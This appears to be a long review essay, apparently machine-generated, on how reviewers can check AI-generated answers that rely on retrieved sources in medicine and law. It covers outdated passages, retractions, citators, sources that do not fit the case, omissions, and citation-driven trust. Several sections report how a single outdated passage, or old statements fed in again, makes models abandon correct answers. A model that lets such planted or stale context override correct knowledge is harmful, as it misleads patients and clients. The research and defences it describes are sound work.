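Yadav tried this on 130 changes drawn from software fixes, using a memory system that retires an old value when a new one arrives. The system answered 98.5% of questions correctly, but only 10.8% after he fed the old statements in again. A rule against reviving retired values restored accuracy to 97.7%, but it would also make the system ignore a genuine return to an old value. Yadav works for a company, used small models and ran each test once, so the proof is stronger evidence than the percentages. A source's recent addition to the corpus is therefore no evidence to a reviewer that the source is in force.

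### What an outdated passage does to a model's answer

A language model may have learned the current advice in training and still give the old advice when the search returns an old document. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often this happens. They collected 317 reversals of official positions in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms, with a dated source for the old answer and the new one. They first put each question to a model without any document. For the questions it answered correctly, they then checked its answer when the prompt also contained one outdated passage. The poisoning rate is

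$$P=\frac{\text{correct answers that became wrong with the outdated passage}}{\text{answers that were correct without any passage}}.$$

Excluding the questions that the model got wrong without the passage separates the errors the passage caused from those caused by gaps in what the model had learned.

Without an instruction to trust the passage, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its correct answers on the medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. An organisation has good reason to give such an instruction, because it wants answers that keep to its documents, but the instruction also makes wrong answers more likely when a document has expired.

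Across four models and all four fields, the rates with this instruction ranged from 17% to 91%. Models were generally most resistant in software and least resistant in medicine, and larger models were not consistently safer. Those four models are old, but GPT-5.5, from April 2026, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. Turning retrieval off would bring back the problem that retrieval was meant to solve. Without documents, twelve models answered between 61% and 90% of the recent medical reversals correctly, compared with 88% to 100% of long-settled ones. The researchers gave six models up-to-date passages, which corrected nearly all of their medical errors.

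The researchers then tested whether dates would help. For 50 reversals with a known changeover date, they kept the old passage, the question and the two possible answers the same and changed only the stated date of the question. One version of the prompt gave only dates. Two others also stated when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. The figures below show how far the share of old answers fell once the passage had expired. A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one whose answers did not change with the date would score 0.

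| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably work out from dates whether a source still applies, which is a little too harsh. Advice from 2015 may well still be in force in 2026, and a prompt that contains only those two dates does not give enough information to tell. The first column therefore reflects missing information as well as weak reasoning, and a reviewer who sees only a publication date lacks the same information. The large models' results in the other columns are more useful because they show how a recorded end date can help.

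A simpler repair is to favour newer documents before the model sees them. The researchers gave each retrieved document $d$ the score

$$\text{score}=\frac{\cos(q,d)+r}{2}+\frac{u}{10},$$

where the cosine is the similarity to the question $q$, $r$ is the document's year rescaled so that the oldest in the index gets 0 and the newest gets 1, and $u$ is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about one source superseding another and 0 if it does not. With correct dates, this lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests on medicine and law, and left it between 53% and 61%.

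The formula may partly explain why the gain was modest. If the documents in an index span forty years, a document four years newer than another gains only 0.5 × 4/40 = 0.05, and the older one still ranks higher if its cosine is more than 0.10 higher. Without dates, the gain almost disappeared. When the researchers supplied wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the up-to-date document, so it did worse than ordinary search.

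These results come from tests of models. The rates measure how often an outdated passage spoils an answer, but not how many of the spoiled answers a human reviewer would approve. One can infer, however, that a model that closely follows an outdated passage will produce text that passes a comparison with its source.

Two doctoral students in the study labelled 200 of the models' answers as up to date, superseded or unclear, and agreed on 76% of them. They were grading for research, without a patient or client in mind, but their disagreement is limited evidence that it can be hard to tell whether an answer reflects the position before or after a change. To test how reviewers handle this, researchers could give them answers based on superseded sources, show some reviewers only the source's date and others when it stopped being valid, and count how many answers each group approves.

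### Where to look, and what each check misses

The oldest tools for checking whether a source is still current are lawyers' citators, which list the later decisions citing a case and flag those that overruled or criticised it. The main American ones are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. According to a summary on the legal research blog beSpacific, Paul Hellyer compared the three services on 357 pairs of cases in which at least one had flagged negative treatment. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs, so they disagreed in 85%. Some of those disagreements may be false alarms by one service, but the sample also excludes any negative treatment that all three missed.

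Niedringhaus (2019), in *Is it a “Good” Case?*, quotes Hellyer's conclusion that the results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using". She also notes that one wrong label can lead to errors in the records of other cases. The LLRX reprint of her review (2019) describes four overrulings that Hellyer examined closely. Each citator got at least one of them wrong, and one citator labelled three as something other than an overruling. A red flag is therefore a good reason to read the later decision, but the absence of a flag is weaker evidence that the case still stands. A flag may also concern only one point in a case, so the reviewer has to check whether the text relies on that point.

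Statutes need a different check, because a legislature can amend one section and leave the rest alone. The British government's legislation website shows many statutes as amended, lets readers view earlier versions, and warns them when its editors have not yet added known changes. Even the amended wording may not show which rule applies, because Parliament may have passed a change that has not yet taken effect, or the amending act may keep the old rule for events before a certain date. The provision keeping the old rule may appear only in the amending act, which the tool may not have retrieved.

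For scientific papers, a reviewer can look up the article in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, or in the Retraction Watch database. PubMed's labels seem fairly reliable for the retractions it has recorded. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) found 7,813 records labelled as retracted, of which only four were retraction notices mislabelled as retracted papers. They could identify the year of retraction for 99.4%. Copies elsewhere are less reliably labelled. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* reports that 98 of 120 sampled retracted papers had a clear label in at least one public version. Five of the 120 were unobtainable, so at least 17 were available to readers without a clear label on any copy.

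Even a perfect retraction label marks only the retracted paper, not later work that relies on it. In an earlier case study that Hsiao and Schneider describe, researchers traced one retracted paper through the articles that cited it and the articles that cited those. In the second group, 23 of 161 citations relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. A guideline can also rely on a retracted trial without being retracted itself, so a reviewer who looks up only the guideline will not find the problem.

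Registers of clinical guidelines are a weaker safeguard. The United States had a national one, the National Guideline Clearinghouse, until its funding ended in 2018, so American reviewers now have to consult private collections or each issuing body's website. The clearinghouse accepted guidelines that their publishers had written, reviewed or revised within the past five years. Ishihara and colleagues report an estimate by Shigeto Yonemura, a doctor and professor of medical law, that about a fifth of authoritative medical material goes out of date within five years. If he is roughly right, a five-year rule would let through a fair amount of outdated advice. A register can show that nobody has replaced a guideline, but new trials may have undermined a recommendation before the publisher issues a new edition.

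### How often authors cite retracted papers without saying so

These checks take a few minutes each, and citations of retracted papers give some idea of how often people do them when nobody requires it. Hsiao and Schneider searched open-access biomedical articles for sentences citing a retracted paper. They counted a sentence as post-retraction only if the article appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, to allow for the delay between submission and publication. Of 13,252 such sentences, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles as they had before the retraction.

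In the other 94.6%, some authors may have known about the retraction and left it out, and others may have mentioned it in a neighbouring sentence. Publication can also take longer than the researchers allowed for, since one study they cite found delays of up to 1,034 days at medical journals. Even so, 5.4% is so low that many authors probably did not know about the retraction.

Earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider collected support this reading. Authors who cited Andrew Wakefield's notorious paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism acknowledged its retraction in 72% of citations between 2011 and 2018. For two retracted Covid-19 papers, the figure was 47.5%. Most studies of ordinary retracted papers found rates below 7%. Authors seem to notice a retraction when they hear about it in other ways, but few retractions get news coverage.

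Retraction does not always reduce citations. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* covers 887 retracted articles on microRNA, small molecules that regulate genes. New articles cited about 70% of them after retraction, and about 30% were cited more often after retraction than before. The Illinois News Bureau quotes Schneider as saying that people may often cite retracted work without knowing it, and that this may depend on how visible the retraction is. Participants in her workshops want journals to attach a standard set of retraction data to each article.

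These authors worked unaided, and nobody had assigned them to check whether each source was still valid. A reviewer given that task may do better. But the authors had advantages that many reviewers lack, since they had chosen the sources themselves and usually knew the field.

### Leaving the page to check it

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites for *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019). The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it closely, and its professional look or official-sounding name often misled them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to see what others had written about the site. Wineburg and McGrew call this habit lateral reading, and it suits checking whether a source is still current.

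People can learn this method to some degree. In a 2022 field study by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, teachers in one American school district taught it in six lessons in high-school government classes. Among the 499 students, those who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources than those in comparison classes.

The lessons were about credibility, however, and a credible publisher's guideline can still be outdated. A pharmacist who leaves the page to find out who issued the guideline will be reassured. To find the new edition, they have to check whether the document has since been changed or replaced, for instance by searching for its title with "updated" or "withdrawn". The trial did not test whether students who had learned to check who published a source would also check whether it was still current.

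### Whether health-care evaluations look for outdated sources

Developers could catch some of these failures before a reviewer sees the text, but few published evaluations are designed to detect them. Zhao, Miao and colleagues mapped 157 studies of RAG in health care for their August 2026 review, *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. Only 47 (29.9%) evaluated the retrieved material separately from the final answer. In the rest, a wrong answer caused by an old document would look like any other wrong answer.

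People can test retrieval separately and still not notice an old edition. The most common measure in the 47 studies was recall, the share of relevant passages that the search finds. If the people who label the test set judge relevance only by subject, an expired passage on the right subject counts as relevant, and finding it raises the score. A test with contradictory sources would come closer to the problem, because old and new editions often contradict each other. Nine of the 157 studies evaluated how the system handled conflicting evidence.

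Zhao and colleagues do not report how many studies tracked document versions, but they include version tracking among their suggestions for monitoring systems already in use. They also warn that two similar tools may behave differently because of unreported differences in their documents. Only three of the studies covered real-world use or monitoring after launch, while 140 tested systems entirely offline. This matters especially for currency because a corpus that is up to date on the day of the test can be out of date a week later, even if no one has changed a file.

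## Checking that the source fits the case, and what is missing

In the third version of the dosing example, the tool quotes a current guideline correctly, but the guideline does not cover patients with poor kidney function. Doctors and lawyers were checking whether sources apply long before retrieval tools existed, and both professions have standard questions for this. Reviewers can use these questions to spot a source that doesn't fit, but a missing source is harder to notice because they have nothing to compare.

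### The questions that doctors and lawyers ask

Doctors often split a clinical question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). A reviewer can fill in these parts for the patient and then for the source. Here is the result for the pharmacist's case, with a few more invented details about the guideline.

| | The patient | The guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adult with high blood pressure and poor kidney function | Adults with high blood pressure and normal kidney function |
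| Intervention | 20 mg of drug D daily | 20 mg of drug D daily |
| Comparison | Adding a second drug | Staying on 10 mg |
| Outcome | Fewer strokes, no serious side effects | Lower blood pressure |

Only the intervention in the source matches the case. Many guideline panels rate medical evidence with a system called GRADE, in which the term for such mismatches is "indirectness". Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. The panel lowers that rating to moderate or below if the trials differ from its question in their patients, treatments or outcomes, or if they didn't directly compare the two treatments in question.

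Indirectness is a matter of degree. A trial in 60-year-olds is still useful evidence about a 70-year-old, but if the kidneys remove a drug from the body, a trial in people with healthy kidneys may be a poor guide for a patient with poor kidney function. The pharmacist has to know how the drug works to tell these cases apart. A certainty rating applies to the question the panel asked. If the tool copies "high certainty" from the guideline into this patient's record, the words match the source, but the panel never rated the evidence for patients with poor kidney function.

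Lawyers ask which legal system governs the dispute and whether an earlier decision binds the court hearing the case. In the American federal system, a district court, where trials take place, must follow the Supreme Court and the court of appeals for its own region, or circuit. It may find a decision from another circuit persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds the source's date, its status and the procedural posture, which is the stage a case has reached. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim at the outset generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a refusal to dismiss doesn't show that the plaintiff would win at trial.

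### A hormone level and a retaliation claim

One question in the evaluation by Kim and colleagues involved a 28 ng/mL level of the hormone prolactin. GPT-4o called the level normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a retrieved passage gave 25 ng/mL as the upper limit. The researchers judged that this limit did not fit the question's context.

A reviewer who checks the answer against the passage can confirm that 28 is above 25, but not that the limit applies to this patient. Normal ranges for prolactin differ between laboratories and between men and women, and levels rise steeply in pregnancy. The reviewer therefore needs facts about the case, such as the patient's sex, whether she is pregnant and which range the laboratory uses, and needs to know that these facts affect the result. A passage that states only the limit contains none of this information.

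*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools. Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's assistant, wrote that the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had not definitively ruled on what employees must prove when they claim retaliation for taking family or medical leave. The assistant cited *Lapham v. Walgreen* for one standard and two district court decisions for another.

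The judges in the three decisions did apply different standards, much as the answer describes, but *Lapham* controls because it is the Eleventh Circuit's own decision and the most recent of the three. To see the error, the reviewer has to know that the employee's case falls within that circuit and that district courts there must follow its appeals court. If the employee had sued in California, *Lapham* would be persuasive but not binding, and the lawyer would need a different source.

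### How far medical experts agree

Kim and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much expert judgements vary. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered the 200 questions with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. The 18 experts made 80,502 annotations, mostly by pairing each must-have statement or reference with each of 16 passages. The earlier figures of 22% relevant passages and 33% coverage come from these annotations. Two experts independently annotated each item in a sample, and the researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

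| What the experts judged | Items | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which retrieved passage a reference came from | 416 | 0.926 | 0.906–0.944 |
| Whether a passage supports a must-have statement | 1,280 | 0.757 | 0.638–0.852 |
| Whether an answer covers a must-have statement | 328 | 0.742 | 0.666–0.812 |
| Whether a statement in an answer is factually correct | 972 | 0.512 | 0.372–0.636 |

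Agreement was highest for matching references to passages, which mostly means comparing titles, web addresses and wording. It was lowest for factual correctness, where the experts had to draw on their own medical knowledge. No task required the experts to judge separately whether a source fitted a particular patient, but judging correctness comes closest because it also depends on knowledge outside the passage.

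The tasks also differ in who did them, since nine experts did the first two in the table and the other nine did the last two. For the second and third tasks, the researchers counted full and partial support as the same grade, which removes one source of disagreement. Lack of training is unlikely to explain the lowest figure, because all nine people judging correctness were medical residents or clinical fellows and had a reference answer to consult. The researchers attribute the variation to differences in clinical background and experience.

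An alpha of 0.512 can easily give the wrong impression of how often the experts disagreed. Most of the statements were correct. Among those with a citation, between 85% and 97% were, depending on the model and the kind of citation. Suppose each expert marks a share $f$ = 7% of statements as false. The chance that a second expert also rejects a statement that the first has rejected is then roughly

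$$f+\alpha(1-f)=0.07+0.512\times0.93\approx0.55.$$

On these assumptions, the two would agree on about 94% of all statements, because they both accept most of them, but the second would confirm only 55% of the first one's objections. That 55% becomes 42% at one end of the confidence interval for alpha and 66% at the other.

So if an organisation has one expert review each text, nearly half of the objections could depend on which expert reviews it. The calculation doesn't show whether the expert who objected was right, but it suggests that a second expert would help much more with judging whether statements are correct than with matching references to passages.

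Strong agreement among raters can also be misleading, as a later study shows. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), three surgeons rated answers about mouth cancer. They agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, of 0.965. They were not supposed to know which answers had used retrieval, but when asked to guess, they were right 98.5% of the time. They may therefore have agreed partly because they all expected those answers to be better. The researchers chose not to base their causal conclusions on these ratings.

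### Better results with a single guideline

Vollmer and colleagues also found retrieval more helpful than Kim and colleagues did. They used newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and had five models answer 50 questions with and without access to a German guideline. The search returned five passages per question and had a recall of 92%. An LLM judge found hallucinated content in 42% of answers without retrieval and 4% with it. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, mainly because the weaker models improved.

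The newer models are only one possible reason for the difference. The German study's corpus was a single 156-page guideline, and the researchers wrote the questions from it, so it always contained the answer. Kim and colleagues took their questions from other sources and searched a collection that included 23.9 million PubMed articles. The German study is good evidence that a tool can find and use a passage in a small, relevant corpus. It provides little evidence about what happens when the guideline doesn't cover the patient, and only five of its 50 questions described a specific case.

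### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues looked directly at whether sources applied. Between March and May 2024, they put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick ones that would make the tools look bad. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since changed their products, so the error rates are out of date, but the way the researchers classified errors is still useful.

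"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counts an answer as hallucinated if it is either incorrect or "misgrounded". A misgrounded answer is correct but misinterprets a source or cites one that does not apply. The paper's example is an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three.

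This definition is stricter than the usual one in computer science, where an answer is grounded if it follows the retrieved documents, even if those documents come from the wrong jurisdiction. It also differs from the standard LexisNexis used when it advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that this claim was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

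Inapplicable authority contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% of those from Westlaw. Multiplying these shares by the tools' hallucination rates shows that the problem affected about 6% to 8% of all questions for each tool. Westlaw's higher overall hallucination rate therefore came from other problems, especially faulty reasoning about passages that often seemed relevant.

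Anyone who knows the court system can easily spot some of the errors. One answer from Westlaw's tool included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. To catch other errors, the reviewer has to open the source. In response to a question about certain deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the tax court. In another answer, it presented the California decision *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it.

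A reviewer may need to check more than the cited case. Asked about abortion, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described the *Casey* standard and which no court had overruled. LexisNexis's citator correctly gave *Reynolds* a positive symbol, so the reviewer also had to check *Casey*, on which *Reynolds* relied.

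Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out cases that its citator had flagged. If so, a safeguard against bad citations left the error in the text but removed the citation that would have exposed it.

A fourth person, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grades at a kappa of 0.77, so the categories seem workable. But the questions were deliberately hard, so the rates do not estimate how often the tools failed in everyday use. The researchers also acknowledge that an overruled case, which they counted as a failure, can still be a useful starting point for research.

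### What has happened since

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle, which becomes clear only on reading the case. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public database run by the lawyer Damien Charlotin lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, mostly from products other than Westlaw and Lexis. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

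The database cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most people in the database had used general chatbots, particularly ChatGPT, and that specialised tools seem more reliable but not error-free.

Courts may also leave such errors out of their findings. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports a New York case in which the judge fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations. His findings left out citations to real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, though he called such citations "grossly misleading".

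Controlled tests remain scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that tests appear slowly while the tools change quickly, and that different tests measure different tasks. For example, the next test of Westlaw and Lexis measured how completely they can survey state law, so its figures cannot show whether the tools have improved since 2024.

### What the search never found

A reviewer who reads only the cited passages cannot tell what the search missed. For 31% of the questions in the medical evaluation, none of the 16 retrieved passages supported any must-have statement. The share was 25% for patients' questions and 37% for the longer exam-style questions, whose many clinical details may have made the search harder.

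Retrieval can cause a model to omit things it would otherwise have included. Among must-have statements that no retrieved passage supported, Llama-3.1-8B covered 51.3% without retrieval and 44.8% with it, while GPT-4o's coverage fell only from 64.2% to 62.1%. GPT-4o's coverage fell more, from 65.3% to 60.6%, for statements where the search had found a supporting passage but GPT-4o did not cite it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the other passages distracted the models.

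In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) measured what legal research tools miss. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a given rule on unemployment insurance. Their answer key was a survey that attorneys at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile. They tested the survey features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, along with STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build. Precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of existing rules that it found.

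| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Lexis+ AI was more accurate overall than Westlaw AI, but its errors were harder to find. One question asked which states offer an alternative way to calculate a claimant's past earnings. The official survey listed 38. Lexis+ AI named 19 states, of which 15 were on that list. A reviewer could read the cited law for all 19 and remove the wrong ones, but would not learn about the 23 listed states it had missed. Westlaw AI named 49 states, including 37 of the 38. A reviewer would have much more to read, but could find nearly all the errors that way.

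Repeating a question with a narrower scope can expose some omissions. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, so a changed answer is a useful warning. But Westlaw AI gave the same 24 answers both ways, and seven were wrong, so getting the same answer twice is only weak reassurance.

The human survey was incomplete too. STARA reported 181 rules that the attorneys had not listed, and 135 of them existed. Some states used unusual wording or put the rule in a definition or cross-reference, where a person compiling tables could easily overlook it. For Michigan, the survey had missed nine rules across 31 questions.

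The comparison between tools is less reliable than this finding. The researchers checked the answer key thoroughly only where it disagreed with STARA, their own tool, so the table gives corrected figures only for STARA. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so they had to cut most of the explanation they gave the other tools.

STARA also made applicability errors. When asked how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, it quoted a formula that is still in the state's code but covers only benefit years beginning before October 2000. The researchers note that they did not specify in their question whether historical rules counted. The quoted text included the cutoff date, so a reviewer could have caught the error by comparing that date with the date of the claim.

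When the right source is missing, a model may use a similar one instead, and a reviewer may not notice that anything is missing. Demir used CaseHOLD, a test in which a model reads an excerpt from a court opinion and picks which of five holdings (what a court decided) belongs to the case it cites. Demir replaced the right holding in 1,670 items with a similar one from another case and added the option "none". Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of these items.

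These were mostly small, cheap models working with little reasoning, and a multiple-choice test is very different from a full research tool. Still, the result suggests that when the right authority is missing, a model may cite the closest one it has. The reviewer then sees a real source that doesn't quite fit, and the poor fit may be the only clue that a better one exists.

Finding the better source requires a search that doesn't start from the tool's answer. The PICO table can help if the pharmacist fills in the patient's column before reading the tool's text, because "poor kidney function" will already be listed as something to search for. The pharmacist must also decide what a complete answer should contain. The agreement figure of 0.742 for completeness doesn't cover that step, because Kim and colleagues' experts were given the must-have statements. For the exam-style questions, GPT-4o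 had selected those statements from explanations written by experts.

### Accurate answers that mislead

An answer can also mislead when every sentence is true and has a source. Wong, Ali and colleagues argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) that search tools take patients' questions too literally. Someone who searches for the symptoms of a condition probably believes that the condition exists. If many doctors doubt that it does, an accurate list of symptoms reinforces the belief and omits the doubt, which is what the person most needs to know about. The tools also take facts from balanced documents without their context. One answer included the fact that many patients choose a double mastectomy to avoid the cancer returning, but left out the source's explanation that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in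 high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations.

To see how common this is, the researchers ran 178 searches on Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. For 13 disputed diagnoses, they searched once for the name alone and twice for the symptoms. Both services always mentioned the controversy when the researchers searched for the name alone. When they searched for symptoms, Google mentioned it in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%.

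For 28 medical procedures, they asked why each was safe and why it was dangerous, and compared the pages cited in the two answers. Their measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of pages in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The average overlap between the pages cited in the two answers about a procedure was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If every answer had cited ten pages, the two would have shared roughly three pages on Google and five on Perplexity. When the researchers asked about complications, only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave any figures for how often they occur.

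The evidence on disputed diagnoses is the most convincing, because both services mentioned the controversy when asked about the same conditions by name. They could evidently find the information, and the wording of the search affected whether they included it. The comparison of "safe" and "dangerous" is weaker evidence, since an ordinary search engine would also return different pages for those words. One objection to the evidence on complications is that someone who asks for a list of them may already know the benefits. Wong and colleagues reply that people searching for health information tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe. The objection carries less weight for reviewed text, which may reach people who never saw the question.

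The study has other limits. The researchers wrote the searches to probe for this behaviour, so the percentages do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and the researchers spot-checked the labels. Both search services have changed since the study.

Kim and colleagues provide some independent support. They asked two models, "How long does this year's flu usually last?" Without retrieval, both models described how long the illness lasts, but with retrieval they described the length of the flu season, probably because the passages discussed past epidemics. A reviewer who checked that answer against its sources without rereading the question could easily have approved it.

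Evidence from law is more mixed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the most worrying outcome for people without a lawyer, and probably the most likely, is that a model builds on their mistaken idea of the law. Yet the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on the 22 questions with a false premise, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the mistake. However, the scoring was more generous for these questions, because a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no pertinent sources. The premises were also plain errors of law, such as the claim that negligence by the government can violate due process. It may be easier for a tool to correct a statement like that than to question an assumption hidden in a request for symptoms.

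A reviewer can test for such an assumption by asking the tool the neutral or opposite question and comparing the sources. This test does not measure how much harm the original answer would do. Wong and colleagues assessed what the answers left out, but not what readers came to believe. Researchers could measure that by giving some people the generated answer and others the pages it cites, then asking both groups whether the condition is disputed or how risky the operation is.

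## How citations change trust and checking

Most of the checks described so far begin with the reviewer opening the cited passage, the publisher's website or the patient's record. A citation makes the passage easier to find, but it may also make checking seem less necessary. A busy pharmacist may approve a sentence about drug D because the numbered link after it makes it look as if somebody has already checked it. Experiments have found evidence of both effects, mostly among members of the public rather than reviewers.

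### Why people leave sources unopened

When a person writes a text, its citations give readers some reason to trust it even if they never open the sources, because an author who cites falsely risks exposure. That incentive can be weak, as the error rate that Baethge and Jergas found in medical papers shows. Software that attaches a link to a sentence has no reputation to lose, so a reader who treats the link like an author's footnote is relying on a safeguard that may not exist.

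In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means no longer monitoring them. On this view, a citation can raise trust by making it possible to check an answer, whether or not anyone does.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), as summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), argue that people skip independent verification because they divide limited attention between tasks, and that this is especially likely under a heavy mental load. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. A pharmacist who has approved 200 sound answers would be at particular risk of missing an error in the 201st, especially if the phone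 is ringing.

The evidence on mental load is mixed, however. In their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues expected complex tasks and interruptions to increase automation bias, but neither did. In a 2017 review of automation bias, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera argued that the bias can occur even when people have only one task, and that much depends on "verification complexity", or how hard it is to check the automated output. This may explain the result, since an interruption takes time but doesn't make a drug reference harder to understand.

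Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treat the decision to check as weighing the effort against the benefits. They had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. People over-relied on the AI less when an explanation made its suggestion much easier to check than the maze was to solve, and when they could earn more for a correct answer.

A simple inequality captures the main idea. Checking a claim is worthwhile if

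$$p\,d\,L>c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the claim is faulty, $d$ the chance that the check reveals the fault, $L$ the loss that catching it would prevent and $c$ the cost of the check. Suppose 2% of a tool's claims are faulty, and a three-minute check reveals 80% of the faults. The pharmacist then has to make 1 / (0.02 × 0.8) = 62.5 checks, on average, to find one fault, which takes just over three hours. That may be well worth it if the fault could harm a patient, but nearly all of those checks will seem to have been a waste of time.

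People form an impression of how likely an error is, though they don't do this calculation. A link lowers $c$ because the source is one click away, but it probably also lowers the reader's estimate of $p$ because the answer looks more reliable. If the link halves the effort of checking but makes an error seem a quarter as likely, checking becomes less attractive.

Reviewing also takes effort after the check. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A reviewer who rejects a claim often has to find the right answer and rewrite the sentence, so even someone who has opened the source has a reason to let a doubtful claim through.

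### How often people look at the sources

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people in March 2024 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers. The researchers cut each one to three sentences and showed it with zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants could see its web address by moving the mouse over it.

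Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.77%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once, and those shown five citations were more likely to check. Ding and colleagues counted seeing a source's address as a check, so participants probably read the source for an even smaller share of answers.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, counted clicks on links instead. Their 308 participants, also from Prolific, opened at least one source for 25.8% of the answers that had any, though 189 of them never opened a source and 45 did so every time. The rate was 63.8% in an earlier study by the same researchers, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. The researchers note that thinking aloud can change people's behaviour. These participants were also using a real chatbot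 and weren't allowed to search the web themselves, which gave them more reason to use its links.

People may not open sources even when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine systems, study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, a task close to a reviewer's. The students hovered over references and clicked on them less than 25% of the time on every system. Engagement was highest on ChatGPT, where they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate.

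| Study | Participants | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 197 online participants who saw citations | Hovering over a number to see the address | 9.77% of cited answers |
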